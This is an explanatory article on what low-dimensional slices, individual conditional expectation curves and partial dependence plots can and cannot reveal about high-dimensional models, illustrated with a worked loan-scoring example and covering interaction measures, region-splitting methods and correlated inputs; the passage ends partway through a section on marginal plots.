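# What people can learn about a high-dimensional model by inspecting low-dimensional slices of it

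## What a slice of a model shows

A predictive model turns inputs into an output. It might turn an applicant's income, debts and employment into a credit score, or the pixels of a photograph into a label. A graph can show a model with one input in full as a line, and a model with two inputs as a surface. Many models in use have dozens or even millions of inputs, too many to graph in full, so statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers look at slices. They vary one or two inputs, keep the others fixed, and plot the model's output.

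Slices take little compute, they work on any model you can run, and anyone who can read a line graph can read one. But a slice is a line or a plane through a space with far more dimensions, so it leaves out nearly all of that space. Which model failures do these plots reveal, which do they miss, and what can we justifiably conclude from them?

### Definitions

Write the model as a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ of $d$ inputs that returns a single number. A *base point* $b=(b_1,\dots,b_d)$ is one complete setting of the inputs. The one-input *slice* through $b$ along input $j$ is

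$$s_j(t;b)=f(b_1,\dots,b_{j-1},\,t,\,b_{j+1},\dots,b_d).$$

A one-input slice plots the output of the model $f$ against the value $t$ of one input, while every other input keeps its value from the base point $b$. A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ such slices through each base point, and each slice has the value $f(b)$ there. A two-input slice varies two inputs and gives a surface, which software usually draws as a heat map. A slice may change shape when the base point changes.

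Any combination of values can serve as a base point, including one that nobody has ever observed. If the base point is a case from the data, the slice is an *individual curve*. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, called it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve; "ceteris-paribus profile" is another name for the same thing. With $n$ cases $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ in the data, the *partial dependence curve* is the average of the $n$ individual curves:

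$$PD_j(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_j\big(t;x^{(i)}\big).$$

To compute the partial dependence on input $j$ at a value $t$, an analyst sets input $j$ to $t$ in all $n$ cases, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs.

### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants from their income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in thousands, and from whether they are self-employed ($x_3=1$) or employees ($x_3=0$). The invented model is

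$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=40+0.5x_1-x_2+x_3(40-x_1).$$

The score is $40+0.5x_1-x_2$ for an employee and $80-0.5x_1-x_2$ for a self-employed applicant, so each extra thousand of income raises an employee's score by half a point and lowers a self-employed applicant's by the same amount. The lender has data on four applicants. The last three columns give the model's score after the analyst sets income to 20, 40 or 60 and leaves debt and employment unchanged.

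| Applicant | Income | Debt | Self-employed | Actual score | Income set to 20 | Income set to 40 | Income set to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | no | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 20 | no | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 30 | no | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 20 | yes | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | | | | 40 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

Applicant A's individual curve is $f(t,10,0)=30+0.5t$, which gives 40, 50 and 60 at incomes of 20, 40 and 60. The curves for B, C and D are $20+0.5t$, $10+0.5t$ and $60-0.5t$. The partial dependence is the average of the four curves, $30+0.25t$. It is $(40+30+20+50)/4=35$ at an income of 20, $160/4=40$ at 40 and $180/4=45$ at 60.

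The average curve rises by 10 points across the table, but no applicant's curve does. Three rise by 20, and D's falls by 20. At incomes of 20 and 60, the average does not match any applicant's score.

### Slices, averages and projections

A scatterplot of the applicants' actual scores against their incomes is a more familiar picture. It is a *projection*, which shows every case but drops the inputs that have no axis. In the loan data it shows three dots in a flat row at 40, because debt rises with income among these applicants and cancels income's effect on the score. B and D fall on the same dot, although extra income would raise B's score and lower D's.

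So one model and one input yield a flat scatterplot, a gently rising partial dependence curve, and four individual curves, one of which slopes down. All of these are accurate, but they show different things, and problems arise when a reader mistakes one for another. The scatterplot shows the scores that people with different incomes actually received. An individual curve shows the score the model would return for one applicant if only the income entry changed. The partial dependence curve shows the mean score if every applicant had the same income entry.

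Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017), in *Sliceplorer*, warn that projections create "false distances", since points that are close together on the screen may be far apart in the full space, a distortion that slices avoid. Doknic and Möller (2022), in *FuNNscope*, a tool for inspecting small neural networks, object to the habit of calling slices projections. They compare a slice to an MRI image, which shows the densities on a single plane through the brain. Like the MRI image, a slice is exact on its plane but shows nothing outside it.

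### Where slicing came from

Jarke van Wijk and Robert van Liere introduced HyperSlice in 1993 for scientists who had to explore functions of many variables, such as the results of simulations. A follow-up paper, *Visualization of multi-dimensional scalar functions using hyperslice* (van Liere and van Wijk, 1994), describes the display as a square grid of panels. One-input graphs run down the diagonal, two-input slices fill the rest, and all of them pass through a "current point", which is another name for the base point. Van Liere and van Wijk admitted that a single slice covers only a very limited part of the space, so they had the user explore it by moving the base point. Dragging a panel with the mouse moves the point and updates the other panels.

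Statisticians avoided relying on a single base point by averaging slices over many of them. Friedman (2001) introduced this average, called partial dependence, in *Greedy function approximation*. Friedman considered it a useful summary provided that the shape of the slices does not depend too strongly on the other inputs. Because this condition often fails, Goldstein and colleagues plotted all the individual curves thirteen years later instead of averaging them.

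Sliceplorer, a tool from computer graphics, gives a similar picture. It overlays many one-input slices in one plot per input, so a model with ten inputs needs ten plots, whereas a full set of two-input slices would need 45. Torsney-Weir and colleagues acknowledge that a single plot does not show interactions (the effect of one input depending on the value of another). To compensate in part, the tool highlights all the slices that share a base point when the user selects one of them. A year later, in *Hypersliceplorer*, Torsney-Weir, Möller and colleagues (2018) used two-input slices to show many-dimensional shapes, and noted that the views may differ vastly with the base point.

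Sliceplorer's plots look like the individual curves of Goldstein and colleagues, but the two methods choose base points differently. Goldstein and colleagues take theirs from the data, so the points are concentrated where cases are common. Sliceplorer spreads its points evenly through the input space with a Sobol sequence, a standard method for filling a space with few points. Some of these points are combinations of inputs that no case has, and an inspector must then decide whether the model's behaviour there matters.

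### Slices through a neural network

A single pixel, or a single one of a network's billions of weights, is seldom what an inspector cares about. Researchers therefore slice networks along a *direction*. They pick a base point $z$ and a vector $v$ with one entry per coordinate, and plot

$$g(\alpha)=F(z+\alpha v)$$

as the number $\alpha$ varies. Many coordinates may now change at once, but they change in lockstep, so the result is still one line through the space. The ordinary one-input slice is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.

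The line can run through the network's inputs. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) plots a classifier's output along the straight path from one image to another. Most paths crossed the boundary between two classes once. Multiple crossings were more common for test images than for training images.

A slice can also run through the weights. The base point is then the trained network, and the plotted quantity is its error over a whole dataset. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this with benchmark scores for language models of seven or eight billion weights. Along random directions they found a basin, where the scores stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. They then used an optimiser to search around the same trained network for the direction in which a step of the same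 length did the most damage. Along that direction, the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) averages the loss over 100 random directions in case any one is unrepresentative, which is sensible for describing typical surroundings. It would be a poor way to find the most damaging direction, since a random draw is very unlikely to come close to one particular direction among billions of dimensions.

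The third place to take a slice is the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes a text. Adding a multiple of a vector to them is called *steering*, and a plot of the output against the multiplier is a slice. Here too, the result depends on the choice of direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a sweep over 20 multipliers along a direction learned from data had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points. The effect along a random direction was −0.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports a wider gap, using seven doses of steering. The model's preference for the verdict "correct" over "incorrect" rose by 2.39 logits (units of the raw score behind a model's probabilities) per unit of dose along the fitted direction, and by 0.0001 along matched random directions. The layer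 also mattered. With one answer format, the slope was 0.46 at three quarters of the network's depth and −0.16 at nine tenths.

Averaging steering results over prompts can hide prompts that move the opposite way, just as the rising mean hid applicant D's falling curve. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure "steerability" as the slope of the straight line that best fits the mean output as the multiplier grows, which is the slope of a slice averaged over prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared individual prompts with and without steering, on 36 datasets and a Llama 2 chat model. All seven of their methods for building the vector moved the average in the intended direction, but about a third of the prompts moved the opposite way, with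 the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported datasets in which almost half the prompts moved the opposite way.

### Two conclusions and four kinds of failure

Plots of low-dimensional slices are much better evidence that a model has a failure than that it has none.

An inspector can show that a model fails by finding one input at which its output is wrong. If a slice leads the inspector to such an input, anyone can run the model there and check, however much of the space the plots left out. The inspector does need some standard for what the right output would have been. A partial dependence curve requires an extra step because its values are averages, which may not match the model's output for any case. If the average score at some income exceeded the permitted maximum, at least one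 individual curve would also exceed it there, and the inspector would still have to find which one.

Slices can't establish that a model never fails within some range of inputs, because they cover few of those inputs. Statistics can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Chen and colleagues tested random directions through the weights of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave its score on a safety benchmark unchanged at a given step size. The result is sound for most directions, but almost a tenth could still cause trouble, and the same researchers had found ruinous directions by searching for them.

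How far either conclusion is within reach depends on the kind of failure, and four kinds will recur.

The most obvious fault a slice can show is a *wrong shape in one input*. If the lender's model lowered everyone's score as income passed 50, every individual curve would bend down at 50, and so would the average curve. An inspector who knows that scores should rise with income would notice at once.

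An effect can also *reverse for a subgroup*, as applicant D illustrates. Goldstein and colleagues give a medical example, a model fitted to 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat, but the individual curves ranged from a predicted gain of three points on a depression scale to a loss of three. The model generally favoured therapy for married patients and the drug for unmarried ones. Such a reversal is an error only if people don't really respond that way, and an inspector who has seen only the average will not think to check.

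A *rare-region failure* is wrong behaviour that occurs only when several inputs take particular values together. If the loan model had a bug that made it return 100 for any self-employed applicant with an income above 55 and a debt below 5, no number in the table would change. None of the twelve individual curves, one for each of the four applicants and three inputs, would enter the faulty region either. D, the only self-employed applicant, has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, so both would have to change, and changing one input for A, B or C would not be enough. A two-input slice through D, over income and debt, would cross the region, but an inspector would have to think of drawing it.

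The last is *wrong behaviour in an extrapolation region*, where the model had little or no training data. The highest score on any curve in the table, 60, is the model's output for applicant A's debt of 10 combined with an income of 60, and nobody in the data resembles that. Individual curves and partial dependence curves both routinely extend into such regions (accumulated local effects curves, a later alternative, mostly stay near the data). Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which two inputs were never positive together, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its individual curves still rose smoothly through the empty quadrant, where its predictions happened to follow the formula behind the data. With a real model that formula is unknown, so a viewer can't tell from a smooth curve whether the predictions in an empty region are right. Goldstein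 and colleagues recommend marking each curve with a dot at the case's real value, so that a viewer can see where the data stop.

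## Theory: what slices miss when inputs interact

If a model has no interactions, one slice per input determines it completely. An *additive model* is a sum of functions of one input each,

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d),$$

so a change in one input moves the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Its slice along input $j$ through a base point $b$ is $f(b)+g_j(t)-g_j(b_j)$. Adding up the $d$ slices collects the contribution of every input, but counts $f(b)$ $d$ times instead of once. Subtracting the surplus gives back the whole model:

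$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j(x_j;b)-(d-1)\,f(b).$$

The loan model is additive among employees, whose score is $40+0.5x_1-x_2$. Applicant A, with an income of 20 and a debt of 10, scores 40. The score is 60 on A's income slice at an income of 60, and 20 on A's debt slice at a debt of 30. For applicant C, who has that income and that debt, the formula gives $60+20-40=40$, which is C's actual score. Any other employee would work equally well as the base point.

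The formula fails for applicant D, who is self-employed with an income of 40 and a debt of 20. The scores on A's three slices are 50 for that income, 30 for that debt and 60 for self-employment, so the formula gives $50+30+60-2\times40=60$, but D scores 40. The model adds 20 points for self-employment at A's income but none at D's, and no one-input slice through A can show this difference.

Two-input slices can. If no interaction involves more than two inputs, the two-input slices $s_{jk}$ through a single base point determine the model:

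$$f(x)=\sum_{j<k}s_{jk}(x_j,x_k;b)-(d-2)\sum_{j}s_j(x_j;b)+\frac{(d-1)(d-2)}{2}\,f(b).$$

For D this gives $(40+50+50)-(50+30+60)+40=40$, the right score. The one-input slices don't need their own plots, because each is a line across a two-input slice. But there are $d(d-1)/2$ two-input slices, which is 190 for 20 inputs and 4,950 for 100. Looking at 4,950 plots for half a minute each would take 41 hours. If three inputs can interact, a model with 100 inputs needs 161,700 three-input slices, and each is a solid block that a flat plot can't show in full.

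The slices through one base point also can't show that inputs interact only in pairs. For example, all three two-input slices through A miss the imagined bug in the loan model, which affects only self-employed applicants with high incomes and low debts. For a self-employed applicant with an income of 60 and no debt, the formula therefore gives 50, but the faulty model returns 100.

An inspector can check whether the formula holds by comparing its predictions with the model's output at other inputs. One mismatch proves that some interaction involves three or more inputs. Agreement at many random inputs is weaker evidence that no such interaction exists, since a small region where the formula fails is easy to miss.

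### What averaging removes

To see what gets lost when a partial dependence curve averages over the other inputs, it helps to break the model into pieces according to how many inputs each piece involves. Statisticians call this the *functional ANOVA decomposition* (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance). Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use it in the form

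$$f(x)=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots+g_{12\dots d}(x).$$

Here $g_0$ is a constant, $g_j$ is the *main effect* of input $j$, $g_{jk}$ is the pure interaction of a pair, and so on up to a piece that involves every input. If the inputs are independent, the pieces become unique once we require each of them to average to zero over any one of its own inputs. (Correlated inputs need a weaker condition.) Averaging the model over every input except $j$ then wipes out everything but two pieces:

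$$PD_j(t)=g_0+g_j(t).$$

Averaging a model's output over all inputs except two gives a partial dependence surface, which adds the interaction between those two inputs to their individual effects. A model with 20 inputs has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ pieces, one for each subset of inputs. Its 20 partial dependence curves and 190 surfaces show 211 of them, including the constant, because the rest average to zero.

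A slice includes every term that involves its input but shows only their sum, which is $g_j(t)$ plus the interaction terms, with the other inputs held at the base point's values.

The simplest example is $f=x_1x_2$, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is zero, so the curve is flat, and the curve for $x_2$ is flat for the same reason. An analyst who saw only these two plots would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the output exactly.

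Both slices through $(0,0)$ are flat as well, because each equals $0 \cdot t$. Through $(0.5,0.5)$, both slices are the line $0.5t$, which rises from −0.5 to 0.5. Through $(-0.5,-0.5)$, both are $-0.5t$, which falls from 0.5 to −0.5. A single slice that varied both inputs would show the whole function.

Goldstein and colleagues produced the same cancellation in a trained model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit increase in an input $X_2$ when another input, $X_3$, was at least zero, and fell by 5 otherwise. They fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, to these data. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, while the individual curves either rose or fell steeply.

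Partial dependence surfaces would have exposed both of these interactions, but they can fail in the same way. Take three independent inputs, each symmetric around zero, and let the model return the product of their signs:

$$f=\operatorname{sign}(x_1)\operatorname{sign}(x_2)\operatorname{sign}(x_3).$$

The output is always 1 or −1. Averaging over any one input gives zero, because that input is positive half the time and negative half the time. All three partial dependence curves and all three surfaces are therefore flat. The only nonzero piece of the decomposition is $g_{123}$.

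Yet every individual curve jumps by 2 as its input crosses zero, upwards for half of the cases and downwards for the other half. One curve is enough to prove that the input matters. A two-input slice shows a checkerboard of 1 and −1, which proves that the two inputs interact. Discovering that the third input flips the checkerboard takes more than one base point. With all three base values positive, the reconstruction formula for pairs gives 7 at a point where all three inputs are negative, while the model returns −1.

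So individual curves show effects that cancel out when the curves are averaged, but they can still miss an interaction confined to a rare region, like the bug in the loan model.

### Measuring how much the curves disagree

If an input has no interactions, its individual curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction. Differences in height can make this hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues shift the curves to meet at one end of the plot. They also plot each curve's slope and the standard deviation of the slopes, which shows where along the input's range the slopes differ. Colouring the curves by a second input can suggest what causes the difference. In a model of Boston house prices, the predicted price tended to rise with the homes' age in districts with larger homes and to fall with it in other districts.

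*Heterogeneity* measures how much the individual curves differ in shape. To calculate its square, $H_j^2$, we subtract each curve's own mean, take the variance across the centred curves at each value of the input, and average these variances.

In the loan data, the centred income curves of A, B and C are −10, 0 and 10 at incomes of 20, 40 and 60, while D's is 10, 0 and −10. The variances at the three incomes are 75, 0 and 75, which average to $H^2$ = 50, so the typical disagreement, $H$, is about 7 points. The debt curves all fall by one point per thousand, so their heterogeneity is zero.

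Herbinger and colleagues prove that heterogeneity measured this way depends only on interactions, because centring removes effects that involve only the other inputs, and the input's main effect is the same in every curve. With independent inputs, $H_j^2$ equals the total variance of the interaction pieces that contain input $j$. It includes interactions of every order, so it detects the product of three signs, but it doesn't identify which other inputs are involved.

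The usual tool for that is the *H-statistic*, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence. If inputs $j$ and $k$ don't interact, their partial dependence surface is the sum of their two curves. After centring all three to have a mean of zero, the statistic measures how far the surface departs from that sum over the $n$ cases in the data:

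$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i}\big[PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})-PD_j(x_j^{(i)})-PD_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_{i}PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})^2}.$$

The statistic is 0 when the surface is additive and 1 when it consists only of interaction. Friedman and Popescu define similar statistics for interactions between one input and all the others together, and among three inputs. They recommend first testing one input against the rest, then testing pairs to find which inputs it interacts with, and testing triples if there are several.

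| | $x_1x_2$ | Product of three signs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence curves | flat | flat |
| Partial dependence surfaces | show the full function | flat |
| Individual curves for $x_1$ | straight lines with slopes from −1 to 1 | jump by 2, up or down |
| Squared heterogeneity of $x_1$ | 1/9 | 1 |
| H², one input against the rest | 1 | 1 |
| H² for a pair | 1 | 0/0 |

This procedure stops too early on the product of three signs. Each input interacts with the rest, but no pair interacts, so an analyst who follows the steps literally never tests triples. The analyst can still infer a higher-order interaction, because an input that interacts with the rest but with no single partner must be part of one.

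On real data, the 0/0 in the table becomes one small error divided by another, because estimated surfaces are never perfectly flat, and the statistic can take almost any value. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, warn that a small denominator produces spuriously high values, and that correlated inputs can also inflate the statistic. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found a similar problem on simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted. The H-statistic missed that pair and ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs highest. Small denominators are a likely cause, since irrelevant inputs have nearly flat surfaces.

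Inglis and colleagues use only the numerator, averaged over the cases and square-rooted, which gives a result in the units of the output. This reduces the false alarms, but for the product of three signs the result is correctly zero for every pair, so it doesn't reveal the three-way interaction. Computation is another limit, because the number of model runs per pair grows with the square of the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, each of the 190 pairs among 20 inputs takes roughly a million runs.

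Neither measure has a natural threshold above which an analyst should take it seriously. Friedman and Popescu's solution, described in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017), is to generate artificial datasets without interactions, fit a model to each, and see how large the H-statistic gets by chance. Similarly, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes in the data, retrain the model, and measure the heterogeneity again.

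### Splitting the data into regions

When an analyst finds that the curves disagree, the natural fix is to group cases whose curves agree and draw one average curve per group. For the loan model, separate income curves for employees and the self-employed would reduce the heterogeneity from 50 to zero.

For each input, *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters the individual curves by the similarity of their slopes. It then labels each cluster with the single threshold on a single input, such as "temperature above 20", that best separates the cluster from the remaining cases. Finally, it merges clusters whose labels are nearly the same. The user sees the overall partial dependence curve with a handful of labelled exceptions.

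REPID and its successor GADGET, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, start by searching for thresholds at which to split the cases. In GADGET, the analyst specifies which inputs' curves should agree within each group and which inputs can be used for splitting. The program tries every threshold on each allowed input, adds up the curves' heterogeneity in the two resulting groups, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search within each group until it meets a stopping rule. REPID is the special case with one input of interest, where any of the other inputs can be used for splitting.

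Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on 500 simulated cases in which the slope of $X_1$ was 3 for positive $X_3$ and −3 otherwise. They trained a small neural network on these cases, and a single GADGET split, at $X_3=-0.003$, removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in the network's curves for $X_1$.

Herbinger and colleagues also prove that the heterogeneity reaches zero after enough splits, provided that the algorithm may split on every input involved in the interactions. This guarantee is weak because, with finite data, splitting can continue until every region holds one case, and a region with only one curve has no heterogeneity. They note that analysts will rarely want to run the algorithm that far.

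For $x_1x_2$, the slope of $x_1$'s curve changes continuously with $x_2$, so no finite number of regions can eliminate the heterogeneity. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into $m$ equal strips lowers the squared heterogeneity of $x_1$ from $1/9$ to $1/(9m^2)$. Two strips remove 75% of it, and four remove 94%.

In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem with an invented model of electricity use. Regions worked when the effect of the hour depended on whether it was a weekend, but failed when the effect varied smoothly with temperature. Their alternative cuts the range of one input into intervals and measures the model's slope in each interval for each case. It then fits an additive model that predicts the slopes from the other inputs, so each fitted curve shows how one of those inputs changes the first input's effect.

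With independent inputs and only pairwise interactions, SAILS classified the shape of every simulated interaction correctly. When Heiß and colleagues added several three-way interactions, it still detected interacting inputs well, but its pictures blended the pairwise and three-way interactions. On the product of three signs, SAILS would find no interaction partner for any input. But its additive fit would explain almost none of the variation in the slopes around zero, and its goodness-of-fit check should detect this.

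*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) explains one chosen case, such as a winter weekend in a bike-rental dataset, without dividing up the data. It first plots the average prediction at each hour over all cases, which peaks at rush hour. When the user adds the day of the week, FINCH averages only over cases with a similar day, and the curve has a single afternoon peak instead. Adding the season narrows the group again. Because FINCH never alters a case, its curves are averages over real cases, not slices. They can show interactions of any order, but only around the case the user picked.

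### A bound from heterogeneity

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) partly answers whether low heterogeneity guarantees that a few curves describe the model well. It introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which predict by adding up one curve per input, like an additive model. But each input may have several curves, and the values of the other inputs determine which one applies. To find the regions where each curve applies, the training procedure first fits an unrestricted model $f$ and then makes splits that reduce the heterogeneity of $f$.

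The paper's Proposition A.1 limits how far the best CALM with given regions can be from $f$:

$$\min\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f_{\text{CALM}})^2\big]\;\le\;d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{r}P_{i,r}\,H_{i,r}^2,$$

where $P_{i,r}$ is the share of cases in region $r$ of input $i$, and $H_{i,r}$ is the heterogeneity that remains there. The proof writes $f$ as a constant plus $d$ parts, $\psi_1+\dots+\psi_d$, where $\psi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ including its interactions. Within a region, the best single curve for $\psi_i$ is its average, and the mean squared error of that curve is the squared heterogeneity of $\psi_i$. The errors of the $d$ curves then add up, and the square of a sum of $d$ numbers is at most $d$ times the sum of their squares.

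The proposition assumes that the parts add up to $f$ exactly, that each input is independent of the others within its regions, and that the curves are fitted without error. The $H$ in the bound is the heterogeneity of the parts $\psi_i$, but the training procedure measures the heterogeneity of the individual curves of $f$, which the paper calls a computable proxy.

For $x_1x_2$ without any splits, the best additive approximation is the constant zero, with mean squared error $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19$. Each input's individual curves have a squared heterogeneity of $1/9$, so the formula gives $2\times(\tfrac19+\tfrac19)=\tfrac49$, four times the true error. This use of the formula violates the assumption, because it counts the full interaction for both inputs and the two parts add up to $2x_1x_2$. Giving each input half of the interaction satisfies the assumption. Each squared heterogeneity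 is then $1/36$, and the bound is $2\times\tfrac{2}{36}=\tfrac19$, the true error. If one input gets the whole interaction, the bound is $2/9$.

When the inputs are independent and there are no splits, the functional ANOVA decomposition gives a tighter upper bound on the error, computed directly from the individual curves. The best additive model misses only the interaction terms, so its error is the sum of their variances. The sum of the squared heterogeneities counts each of these variances once for every input in the term, so at least twice. The error is therefore at most half that sum, with no factor of $d$. For $x_1x_2$, the bound is $1/9$, which again equals the true error. For the product of three signs, the bound is 1.5 and the true error is 1, while the formula from Proposition A.1, applied to the individual curves, gives 9.

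These bounds show that if heterogeneity is low for every input, additive curves reproduce the model well on average over the data. The bounds don't show that the model is right, and a good average fit can hide a severe local failure. An error of 50 points for one loan applicant in 100,000 adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error. On its own, that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.16 points.

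### When the regions are themselves high-order

CALMs can represent the product of three signs perfectly, but their training procedure would never find this representation. The procedure grows a separate tree of splits for each input, and accepts a split on another input only if it lowers the heterogeneity by at least 5%. Splitting the curves of $x_1$ by the sign of $x_2$ doesn't lower it at all, because in both halves, half of the curves still go up and half go down, depending on the sign of $x_3$. Splitting on $x_3$ alone doesn't help either. Splitting on both would bring the heterogeneity to zero, but the procedure evaluates one split at a time, so it stops before the first. The resulting CALM predicts zero everywhere and explains none of the model's variation.

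Most three-input interactions are easier to find, because some of their effect shows up in pairs of inputs. The CALM paper includes a simulation in which the curve of $x_3$ takes one of four shapes, depending on the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Splitting on one sign already makes the curves more alike. CALM explained 99.0% of the variance, compared with 71.1% for a model limited to pairwise interactions and 47.6% for an additive one. On 24 real datasets, CALMs closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between additive models and an unrestricted one in regression tasks, and 31% in classification. The curves were easy enough to describe, but they did not capture most of what the unrestricted model gained from interactions.

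On the three signs, VINE would sort the curves of $x_1$ into two perfect clusters, one rising and one falling. But no single threshold predicts which cluster a case belongs to, so VINE's labels would be right only half the time. GADGET would succeed if the analyst asked it to make the curves of all three inputs agree. Splitting at $x_3=0$ leaves the curves of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as mixed as before, but it confines each curve of $x_3$ to one side of zero, where it is flat. This first split removes a third of the total heterogeneity, and one more split in each half removes the rest.

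However, splitting the input space into regions can hide an input's effect. In GADGET's four final regions, two of the three inputs have flat curves because their jumps lie on the borders between regions, where no regional curve shows them. CALMs have a milder form of this problem. In the CALM paper's bike-rental model, the effects of temperature and year depend on whether the hour is before 7 am. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve indicates. The paper marks such jumps with dotted lines and arrows.

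Splitting the data to separate higher-order interactions also leaves fewer cases in each region. For a product of ten signs, GADGET's first split would remove only a tenth of the heterogeneity, and removing all of it would take 512 regions. With 10,000 cases, each region would have about 20, and an analyst would have to read 512 sets of curves.

Looking only at cases similar to a chosen one doesn't avoid the shortage. FINCH averages over at least the 5% of cases most similar to the chosen one, and never fewer than 50. Suppose a model mishandles one case in 1,000, and the user picks one of them from a dataset of 10,000. About 10 cases share the fault, but FINCH averages over at least 500, and the model handles at least 98% of those correctly. Kleinau and colleagues show the user how similar the selected cases are, which can reveal that the group is too broad, but the curve will still look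 much like the normal one.

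## Theory: correlated inputs and curves drawn where there are no data

Many of the results so far assume that the inputs are independent, but in real data they seldom are. Tall people tend to weigh more, large engines tend to be powerful, and in the loan data debt rises with income. A slice varies some inputs while holding the rest fixed, regardless of these relationships, so it soon reaches combinations of values that don't occur in the data.

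### Impossible cases and unseen cases

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy. An analyst who varies the pregnancy input without regard to gender runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

An impossible input, such as a pregnant man, has no correct prediction, so it is hard to say what a wrong one would be. But an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 may well exist, even though the loan data contain nobody like that, and the model's score for that person can be wrong. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers these possible but unseen cases a more important problem than the impossible ones.

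Testing the model on real cases won't reveal such errors. Training fits the model to the cases in the data, and a test normally uses more cases from the same source, so neither says anything about the regions where there are none. The loan data show how much freedom this leaves. Every applicant's debt is exactly half their income, so we can add any multiple of $x_2-0.5x_1$ to the model without changing a single applicant's score. Adding it once gives

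$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=40+x_3(40-x_1).$$

This second model gives every employee a score of 40, whatever their income and debt, and subtracts one point from a self-employed applicant's score for each extra thousand of income. Both models give all four applicants a score of 40. But the partial dependence on income is $30+0.25t$ for $f$ and $50-0.25t$ for $g$. Between incomes of 20 and 60, the curve for $f$ rises from 35 to 45 and the curve for $g$ falls from 45 to 35, and we could not determine which model to believe by testing them on applicants like these.

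Real inputs rarely depend on each other this closely, but a strong correlation leaves models almost as much room to differ where there are no data. Grömping trained two random forests on the same data, with two inputs correlated at −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variance in the outcome, yet over a grid covering all combinations of the inputs, one had a mean squared error two and a half times the other's.

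A model's prediction in a region without data depends largely on the type of model. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. As Hooker and Mentch explain, a box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training cases, which may come from either end of the data, depending on where the splits fell. A random forest's prediction in the corner therefore averages the outcomes of cases that are far from the corner and unlike each other.

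A linear model instead continues in a straight line where there are no data. Hooker and Mentch prove that its partial dependence curve for an input has a slope equal to that input's coefficient, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Correlation therefore distorts the curve only if the model is also flexible enough to behave strangely there. But the coefficients may be wrong. In the employee example, $f$ and $g$ are both linear but have different coefficients for income.

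*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves that partial dependence is optimal when the inputs are independent. But for one flexible model of a real dataset, reconstructing its predictions from partial dependence was far less accurate than using the model's mean prediction every time.

### Marginal plots and accumulated local effects

The simplest way to stay out of empty regions is not to alter any case. A *marginal plot* shows the average prediction among the cases that actually have a given value of the input:

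$$M_j(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_j=t\big].$$

In practice, an analyst averages the predictions for cases whose value of input $j$ is close to $t$. For the loan data, this average is 40 at every income, the same flat row as in the scatterplot.

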